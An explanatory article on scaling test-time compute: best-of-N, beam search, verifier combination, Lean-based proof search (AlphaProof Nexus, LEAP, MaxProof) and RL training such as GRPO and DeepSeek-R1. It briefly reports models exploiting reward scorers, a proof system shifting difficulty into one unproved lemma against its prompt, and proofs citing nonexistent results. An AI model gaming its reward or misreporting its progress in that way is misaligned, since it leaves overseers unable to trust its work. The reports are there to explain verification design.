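
The labels for training such a model can come from people who mark each step as right or wrong, or from rollouts. With rollouts, the generator finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer. Rollouts cost less than human labels, but they measure the generator's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is valid.

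In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) first trained a scorer on a public set of human labels, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspected that the labels transferred badly because the labeled solutions came from GPT-4, whereas their own generator was Google's PaLM 2. They then used rollouts instead of the human labels.

Beam search uses step scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Suppose the budget is 16 and each surviving solution gets four continuations. The model writes 16 possible first steps, and the software keeps the four with the highest scores. The model then writes four possible second steps for each, making 16 again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. In Snell and colleagues' version, a weighted vote then picks the answer.

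In lookahead search, the model continues from each step for up to k more steps at temperature 0, and the scorer rates the step by the point the model reaches. This should make the scores more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by k + 1.

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, explores some branches of its tree more than others. Each round starts from the problem and follows branches that have done well so far, with a bonus for branches rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the model adds a new step. The software estimates that step's value and updates the average value of every earlier step on the path.

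| Method | What it expands | What it scores | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Nothing; it samples whole solutions | Finished solutions | All but the top solution |
| Beam search | Every surviving partial solution | The newest step | Low-scoring partial solutions, for good |
| Lookahead search | Every surviving partial solution | The end of a short preview | Low-scoring partial solutions, for good |
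| Monte Carlo tree search | One promising or neglected branch per round | The new step, by a scorer or a rollout | Nothing for good; weak branches get fewer visits |

### When tree search beats plain sampling

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on 500 competition math problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets than sampling whole solutions and taking a weighted vote, but at large budgets this advantage mostly disappeared, and beam search often did worse. Lookahead search was generally the weakest method for the same amount of computation.

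They did not run full Monte Carlo tree search. They argue that lookahead search is a fair stand-in because the random exploration it leaves out mainly helps to learn the values of steps, and their scorer had already learned them. (DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its R1 reasoning model and abandoned it.)

The results depended strongly on difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat plain sampling, and on the hardest level no method made much progress.

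A likely explanation is that the model usually solves easy problems without guidance, so searching harder for high scores mostly finds solutions that the scorer overrates. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare enough that guidance is worth the risk of these errors.

Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each level of problem difficulty and nearly matched the accuracy of 64 ordinary samples with only 16. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. The approach would only reduce the total if estimating difficulty took far less computation.

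They also trained a model to revise its own answers. On easy problems, using the whole budget to revise one answer repeatedly worked best, while harder problems usually needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. About 38% of correct answers became wrong at the next revision, so the system still needed a vote or a verifier to choose an answer from the sequence.

Later work makes it harder to recommend one method in general. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best method depends on the generator and the process reward model as well as on problem difficulty. With a well-chosen search, a 1-billion-parameter model in that study beat a 405-billion-parameter one on competition math problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems and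 found that no method was best in every case.

How well a verifier works also depends on the subject of the questions. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with a process reward model trained on math problems. Compared with a single answer, beam search raised accuracy on competition math from 70.6% to 77.4%, but lowered it on science questions from 56.0% to 44.8%, even though it generated many times more text.

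### Steering without always taking the top score

Fadeeva and colleagues' method is a compromise between beam search and voting. It uses scores to guide each step but chooses partly at random, so one scoring error is less likely to send every solution the same way.

1. The model proposes a next step.
2. One scorer estimates V, the probability that the step is correct. Another estimates Q, the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there.
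3. The software accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α, where a larger α makes it stricter.
4. If it rejects the step, the model proposes another. After five rejections, the software draws one of the five at random, strongly favouring the better-scoring ones.

The system builds five complete solutions in this way and takes a majority vote. It uses two scorers because a step can be correct without being useful. For example, restating the problem is rarely a mistake, so V is high, but Q is low if the restatement brings the model no closer to a solution.

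The effect of α is clear if one step has V × Q = 0.9 and another has 0.45. At α = 1, the software is twice as likely to accept the better step when the model proposes it. At α = 10, it is 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. Even at α = 1, the software rejected all five proposals at about 46% of steps, so it often used the final random draw.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method mainly on a small generator with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math, science, commonsense and logic questions, together with the estimated computation for one math problem.

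| Method | Accuracy | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47.9% | 2.1 |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 5 samples | 54.5% | 52.0 |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search using V | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Beam search using Q, then majority vote | 60.7% | 216.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 1 | 59.5% | 194.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 290.2 |

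The new method's best result is 2.4 points higher than the best alternative's, but it took about a third more computation. Beam search might not close the gap with the same amount of computation, because in a smaller test its accuracy fell when it was given more computation on questions unlike the scorer's training data.

Most of the computation in the more accurate methods went into checking, since the verifier was several times larger than the generator. A majority vote over 25 samples took less computation and was more accurate than a weighted vote over five. With a small generator and a large verifier, it can be better to use limited computation to generate more answers than to check them.

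### Verifiers that write a critique first

The verifiers described so far return numbers without explanation. A generative verifier is a language model that writes an analysis of a solution before giving a verdict. It can redo a calculation or reread the question, and the software can sample several analyses and average their verdicts.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways for models to filter their own answers to math problems, either judging them immediately or explaining the judgement first. When some medium-sized models judged immediately, the answers left after filtering were no better, or even worse. Filtering always helped when medium-sized and large models explained their judgement first.

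Zhao and colleagues used many more critiques, 50 for each of up to 200 solutions. In each critique, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then checked it for errors. On a small set of AIME solutions, this verifier rejected 7% of the correct ones and accepted 7% of the wrong ones. Without the rewriting, those rates were 11% and 12%.

The full procedure would cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten critiques reduced this to about $200, and using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the critiques reduced it to $12.

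Critiquing each solution separately still often left the top solutions with similar scores. On one set of 500 math problems, the three best-scoring solutions to a problem had an average score of nearly 90%. When the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the system compared them in pairs. The model found the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each one. The system repeated every comparison 100 times and returned the solution that won the most match-ups.

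On those 500 problems, majority vote solved 460, critiques alone solved 457, and critiques followed by comparisons solved 467. On another set of 200 math problems, the figures were 118, 125 and 135. These are single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that comparison helps because a disagreement between two solutions shows where a mistake may be, and models often overlook mistakes without such a pointer.

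Zhao and colleagues also found that, among questions with at least one correct solution, the verifier picked a correct answer more often when it had more solutions to choose from. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse with more than 400 solutions, but Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 and used a much stronger model, so the results don't conflict.

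### Combining weak verifiers

Combining verifiers that make different mistakes can also improve verification, but a simple average gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that estimates how accurate each verifier is and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, because it gets most of its information from how often the verifiers agree.

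Suppose three verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike, and make mistakes independently. The 90% and 80% verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Similarly, the 90% and 60% verifiers agree 58% of the time, and the 80% and 60% verifiers 56%. Weaver works backward from the observed rates of agreement to find the accuracies that best explain them.

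Suppose the 90% verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it. A simple vote would reject the answer, but if half of all answers are correct, the odds that this one is correct are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5, or a 60% chance.

The calculation assumes that most verifiers are better than chance and that their mistakes are independent. The first assumption is needed because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 80% and 60%. The second is needed because verifiers that make the same mistakes will look more reliable than they are. Weaver discards verifiers that accept or reject nearly everything, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues still found diminishing returns from adding more, partly because the verifiers had similar biases on hard questions.

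In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver combined 33 reward models and language-model judges. Average accuracy on four sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions was 68.4% for a single answer, 72.2% for majority vote and 87.7% for Weaver. A simple average of ten highly rated reward models reached 69.1%. Coverage was 91.9%, so the generation-verification gap was 19.7 points with majority vote and 4.2 with Weaver.

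Coverage overstates what the models can solve here because three of the four sets are multiple-choice. On one set of four-option science questions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right 28.3% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, yet its coverage over 100 samples was 95.2%. Much of the gap on such questions comes from lucky guesses, not from well-reasoned solutions that a verifier failed to select.

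### Does a model judge answers better than it produces them?

Two studies define the "generation-verification gap" differently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues subtract the accuracy of the selected answers from coverage, so a smaller gap is better. Song and colleagues measure how much accuracy improves when a model filters its answers using its own judgement, so a larger gap is better.

The two measures differ widely on the eight solutions about Jeff and Brad. Three of the eight are correct, or 37.5%. Keeping only those that score at least 0.5 leaves the three that answer 80 and one that answers 400, so 75% of the remaining solutions are correct. Song and colleagues' measure is therefore 37.5 points, a large gain. But coverage on this problem is 100%, and best-of-N returns the highest-scoring solution, which wrongly answers 400, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measure is 100 points, the worst possible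 result.

Song and colleagues tested base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with up to 72 billion parameters. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers to math problems. Gains were also close to zero on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise that its own answer is wrong. The largest Qwen2 model answered 41.45% of these questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgments added 0.28 percentage points.

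A model may be unable to verify answers to a task even when checking them is much easier than producing them, as it is in Sudoku. On 4 × 4 puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen2 model from 8.82% to about 26%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that models see many examples of checked math during training and few of checked Sudoku.

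The factual result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to recognise facts before they can produce them. The researchers also tested commercial models on real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for basketball games from around 2013 half the time, but when given a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

If those rates also applied to the model's own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.06), or about 87%. Davidson and colleagues didn't test this, and there is good reason to expect a smaller gain, because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it finds plausible and may be harder for it to reject than a researcher's. Their test with pop charts supports this explanation, since models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than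 at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

Self-verification also works better with some models than others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried a version that appears to follow Zhao and colleagues' method, with Llama in place of Gemini. It scored 66.9%, slightly below the score for a single answer. On Zhao and colleagues' deliberately difficult set of solutions, GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong ones, while the reasoning model o1-preview identified 69%.

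However, a stronger model does not necessarily gain more from checking its own answers. When Song and colleagues paired different models as generator and verifier, a stronger verifier increased the gain from filtering, but a stronger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect. When a single model improves at both tasks, these effects oppose each other.

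## How are mathematical proofs generated and checked?

Unlike a word problem, a proof has no final number to match, so a checker has to examine the reasoning. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a conventional program can check every step, but if it writes in ordinary English, another language model has to check the proof for mistakes.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A Lean proof starts with one goal, the theorem itself. Each command, called a tactic, either settles a goal or replaces it with others. The proof is complete when no goals remain and Lean's core program, the kernel, has accepted every step.

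Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A proof might treat even and odd n separately, which creates two goals. If a model proves only the even case, Lean rejects the proof and prints the remaining goal and the assumption that n is odd. The message shows where the proof fails, but not whether the missing step is false or just needs a better argument.

Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of any proof, so a model can use it to test the outline of an argument before filling in the details. A finished proof must not contain "sorry".

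### Writing, compiling and revising

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe AlphaProof Nexus, a system they built at Google DeepMind.

1. The user supplies a Lean file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of a proof.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the parts of the file it has permission to change. It can add lemmas, which are intermediate results.
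3. Lean compiles the file. If compilation fails, the error message goes into the model's next turn.
4. If the proof is still incomplete when the session ends, the model adds a comment on what it has learned. The next session starts from that file.
5. When no "sorry" is left, a validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the model has not tampered with the theorem.

Several copies of this loop run independently. The full version also lets them build on one another's unfinished proofs, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so it can't rank unfinished ones. Instead, a cheaper model compares them and gives them chess-style ratings.

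The full version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof's developers used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove the translated statements. For a hard problem, it also trained on variants of the problem before solving it.

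One of the problems the full version solved, number 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how the parts work together. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and B the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). Every number from 0 to 61 is the sum of one number from A and one from B, but 62 and 63 are not. A has no members between 40 and 81, and B has none between 21 and 64, so the largest sum below 64 is 40 + 21 = 61. The problem asks whether the sums have positive lower density, which means that their share of the numbers from 1 to N never falls below some fixed positive fraction, however large N is.

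The model guessed that the density is zero and wrote a proof outline with several unproved lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one of them. The model judged the remaining lemma too big and split it up. The new lemmas included the claims that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together and that the sums have a gap near such powers. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the remaining lemmas.

### How far the simple loop gets

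The full version solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it was given, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the money spent on the 344 that it didn't solve.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the basic version on the nine problems that the full version had solved, and it solved all of them. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but it cost about twice as much on most of the others. This doesn't establish that the two versions are equally capable, because the basic version wasn't tested on any problem that the full one had missed.

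The simple loop needs a strong model. It solved none of the nine with smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. Later models have done much better on the OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested several of them on the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. Lean checks the proofs in both studies, so the improvement came from the proposer and the software around it.

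Checking proofs also takes less time than generating them. In *Eureka* (2026), a public service built on a similar loop, generating text took 86% of the running time and checking proofs in Lean took 9%. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition using an open model with no special training for the task.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

The loop has trouble with long proofs. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) describes a system that first tries to prove a theorem directly and, if that fails, breaks it into lemmas. The model sketches a plan in English, then writes a Lean proof of the theorem that assumes the lemmas. Once Lean accepts this proof, only the lemmas remain to be proved, and the system treats each one as a new theorem. If a plan fails, the system can return to the theorem and try another.

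LEAP keeps all its lemmas in one shared record, so it proves a lemma only once even if two plans need it. The researchers tested these features on 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, using Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout.

| Method | Basic problems solved | Advanced problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 128 independent attempts | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| One attempt, with up to 20 revisions after Lean's errors | 11 of 30 | not reported |
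| Splitting into lemmas, without sharing them | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Splitting into lemmas, with sharing | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Splitting appears to make the largest difference, although the methods didn't use equal amounts of computation. The low scores for independent attempts don't show that Gemini lacked the mathematical ideas, because 128 attempts still solved only 6 basic problems and 1 advanced one when the researchers gave it a correct proof in English to translate. LEAP also proved all nine of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved.

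Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that they are easier to prove. In one failed run, the system replaced a theorem with an identical lemma and repeated the step until its budget ran out. LEAP therefore has a language model review every plan. Without the reviewer, eight runs failed on a problem that the complete system had solved in two runs. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar weakness. Its unfinished proofs often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, even when the prompt forbade this, and some relied on supposedly known results that don't exist.

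Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Goedel-Architect* that repeatedly splitting lemmas can waste effort on a dead end. Their system plans all the definitions and lemmas at the start, tries to prove the lemmas in parallel, and revises the whole plan when some proofs fail.

### When a model has to read the proof

For proofs in English, *MaxProof* (2026), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, uses a single model, MiniMax-M3, to write, check, repair and compare them.

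1. The model writes 32 proofs of the same statement.
2. It checks each proof four times. A check lists errors and gives a score from 0 to 7, the scale used at the IMO. The proof keeps its lowest score and the criticism that came with it.
3. The software picks four high-scoring proofs to improve. It passes over near-duplicates and proofs that already have full marks.
4. The model revises each of the four in two ways. A "patch" corrects the listed errors, while a "rewrite" tries a different route. In both cases the model also sees short summaries of the other proofs and their problems.
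5. The model checks the eight new proofs, and the software adds them to the pool. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have full marks.
6. The four best proofs enter a tournament. The model votes three times on each pair, and the system submits the winner.

One problem can therefore take 32 + 10 × 8 = 112 proofs and 112 × 4 = 448 checks.

Keeping the lowest of the four scores makes it hard for a wrong proof to be accepted. Suppose a single check accepts a flawed proof 20% of the time and rejects a correct one 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. All four checks will accept a flawed proof with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and a correct one with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. Chen and colleagues accept the loss of correct proofs because the pool contains many others, whereas a flawed proof with a high score can misdirect the later rounds. The errors won't be independent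 in practice, since the same model makes all four checks.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), an earlier open model for proofs in English, also relies on a trained verifier, but its developers worried more about false criticism. They added "meta-verification", in which a model judges whether the verifier's reported errors are real, and trained the generator to assess its own proofs. They measured how often single attempts were correct by taking a majority vote over eight of the verifier's analyses. At the error rates above, such a vote would accept about 1% of flawed proofs and more than 99% of correct ones.

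### What MaxProof gained

On the six problems of IMO 2025, M3 scored 27 out of 42 with a single attempt at each problem and 35 with MaxProof. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, its score rose from 26 to 36 with MaxProof. Both MaxProof scores are above the human gold-medal threshold, and an expert review found that every solution with full marks was complete and correct.

Repair helped more clearly on the IMO, where the best of the first 32 proofs for each problem earned 24 points in total and later rounds raised this to 35. The 24 is oddly lower than the 27 reported for single attempts, so the two figures may not be comparable. In the round-by-round scores for the USAMO, the best initial proofs already earned 36 points, the same as the final result. This conflicts with a note in the paper that problem 6 needed four rounds.

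Repair did help on another USAMO problem, where a rewrite in the eighth round produced a proof worth 6 points, but the tournament then chose a proof worth 2. On the hardest IMO problem, every proof scored 0 in every round, so no selection method could have helped.

The published template for the verifier's prompt includes a reference solution. If the contest runs used one, the verifier had information that would not be available for an unsolved problem. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of this kind of system. Its search also generates, verifies and refines proofs in English, and it scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, exactly the gold threshold.

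Formal systems have done about as well as MaxProof on the same contests. *Aristotle* (2025) proved five of the six IMO 2025 problems in Lean, after people had translated the problem statements by hand, and MaxProof got full marks on five. On USAMO 2026, Goedel-Architect proved three problems and MaxProof got full marks on four. A model can approve an incorrect proof, so experts still had to check MaxProof's proofs.

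### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A Lean proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, which includes 0. The resulting statement compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model could then "disprove" Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

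An expert can spot this mistake at a glance, but such mistakes are much harder to spot when the statement depends on long definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. To be sure what the formal version states, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

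Researchers can catch some of these errors with tests. Before AlphaProof Nexus attempted a conjecture about an integer sequence, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's first few terms. A surprising proof can also expose a bad statement. The first formal version of Erdős problem 125 used a different notion of density, and the researchers noticed the ambiguity after the system had proved that version. They corrected the statement, and the system solved the problem again.

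A different mismatch appeared in OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers. About 45% came with Lean code, but Buzzard counts around 38 results for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but readers could easily have assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

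Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it states, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Bugs in Lean are rare, but its developers fixed one in the kernel in 2026. Comparator, a tool that the Lean project launched in June 2026, gives some protection against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it again independently.

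### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

The most famous AI proofs of autumn 2026 came with much more information about how people checked them than about how the models found them. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI fully formalised its results in Lean. A rival group was also working on the problem, and the post describes a new use of Lean as a time-stamp, which lets a group claim a theorem before writing a readable paper.

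*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of about three hours of model work per result in the October release. Most results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). These facts don't show whether the system sampled many proofs, used a separate verifier or ran Lean during the search. A single prompt can start a long chain of thought or a large search program, and OpenAI has not published which it was.

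Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude for months on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A human expert therefore proposed some of the ideas and chose which directions to pursue. No paper documents the search or how the code was written.

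The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof in just a day. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that human experts had vetted, so nobody had to check whether the new code stated the right theorem. Understanding the argument will take far longer, since Alpöge says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI's six papers prove this in two ways. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the Lean proof covers only one. The other uses mathematics that Morrison helped invent, and Morrison has started a public project to formalise it. The papers also claim that infinitely many such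 spaces exist, but 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that the Lean proof covers only the existence of a counterexample. OpenAI has not published how its model searched for either proof.

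## How does verification train a model?

The systems described so far use a verifier to choose among a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model on the verifier's judgements, so that it becomes more likely to write answers that pass. The trained model can benefit from earlier checks without repeating them, whereas a system that searches while answering has to search again for every new question.

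### Keeping the answers that pass

The simplest method is expert iteration.

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a training set.
2. A verifier checks them, and the software discards the ones that fail.
3. The software fine-tunes the model on the rest, which means adjusting the network so that those answers become more probable.
4. The new model answers the problems again, and the cycle repeats.

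STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied this loop to written reasoning. It checked only the final answer, so some solutions with faulty reasoning became training data.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time and by trial and error 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If fine-tuning reproduced the passing answers in their original proportions, accuracy would rise from 25% to 100%, and the model would use algebra 80% of the time and trial and error 20%. In practice, the software draws only a few samples. With eight samples, there is a 66% chance that none solves the problem by trial and error, in which case the next version of the model learns only algebra.

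### Learning from wrong answers too

Expert iteration makes no use of the answers it discards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually learns from both kinds. In one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The software then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

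**advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.**

If 2 of 8 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a correct solution's false starts become more probable along with its good steps.

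| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. But as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, when every reward in a group is 0, the mean and all the advantages are also 0. The problem then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, 85% of its groups of eight will contain no correct solution.

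GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. It divides an answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the version that generated it. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction training favours, that answer stops contributing to the update. Many developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

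The Chinese company DeepSeek published the standard public example of this kind of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from a base model and was given no worked examples of reasoning. At each training step it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

R1-Zero's reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. Software checked accuracy by comparing the final answer with a key or by running code on tests. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the required markers. The team didn't use trained scorers for reasoning tasks because models had learned to exploit them during large-scale training.

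On the AIME 2024 competition, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also became longer and included more rechecking and alternative approaches, though training did not directly reward these changes.

The base model's training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that this exposure let the model generate "plausible solution candidates", which reinforcement learning could then identify and improve.

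R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the team trained a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. They applied GRPO with accuracy rewards and an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. They sampled answers from the resulting model, kept the best, and used them for fine-tuning along with material on other subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, puts the total at about 800,000 examples.
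4. They applied GRPO again to a wider range of requests, and used trained scorers to judge helpfulness and safety. They limited the rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead the model to exploit the scorers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard, a test of user preference |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 77.0 |
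| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.2 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 92.3 |

The finished R1 was barely better at competition math than R1-Zero, so most of the benefit of the longer recipe was in other areas. The first stage used a few thousand examples to take the base model from 15.6% to 59.0% without any reinforcement learning, which raises the question of when copying good solutions is enough.

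### Copying solutions or scoring attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to use a training budget of n examples. A "verifier-free" method imitates n correct solutions from an expert. A "verifier-based" method collects scores for n of the base model's own attempts. STaR is verifier-free by this definition because its fine-tuning only imitates examples, even though it uses a check to select them.

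Their measure of success includes speed. A model earns nothing until it produces the correct answer, then one point for every token left in its budget, H. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that succeeds after 300 earns about 700 points, and one that succeeds after 900 earns about 100.

Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, copying falls short of the best achievable score by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while their verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these expressions equal 100 and 1, though the proof omits constants that would change the actual numbers. The methods differ because some correct solutions are direct while others include long detours, and scores give the model information about which are better that it can't get from copying them all.

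The result depends on two conditions. The base model's solutions must vary considerably in how many tokens they need, which the paper calls heterogeneity. The model must also have a reasonable chance of doing clearly better than its own average, which the paper calls anti-concentration. If every attempt earns about the same score, the model can learn little from the scores.

In an experiment with a small model and an artificial puzzle, reinforcement learning did better than copying when solutions varied a lot. Copying did better when they varied little, mainly because the trained verifier had become less accurate. Verification also had an advantage on real math problems. Those experiments compared copying with best-of-N, so they support using a verifier but don't directly test reinforcement learning.

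The proof also assumes that the expert resembles the base model. It doesn't rule out large gains from copying a much stronger one.

### Teaching a model to check

In the methods so far, the verifier judges the model's solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to do the judging. A model answered math problems, and software used an answer key to label each answer correct or wrong. The model then judged whether a given answer was correct and earned a reward only if its verdict matched the label. Half the answers it judged were correct and half were wrong, so always giving the same verdict would earn the reward only half the time.

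The researchers trained other copies of the same models to solve problems in the usual way. They then tested both versions on six sets of math problems and on judging another model's solutions.

| Model size and training | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
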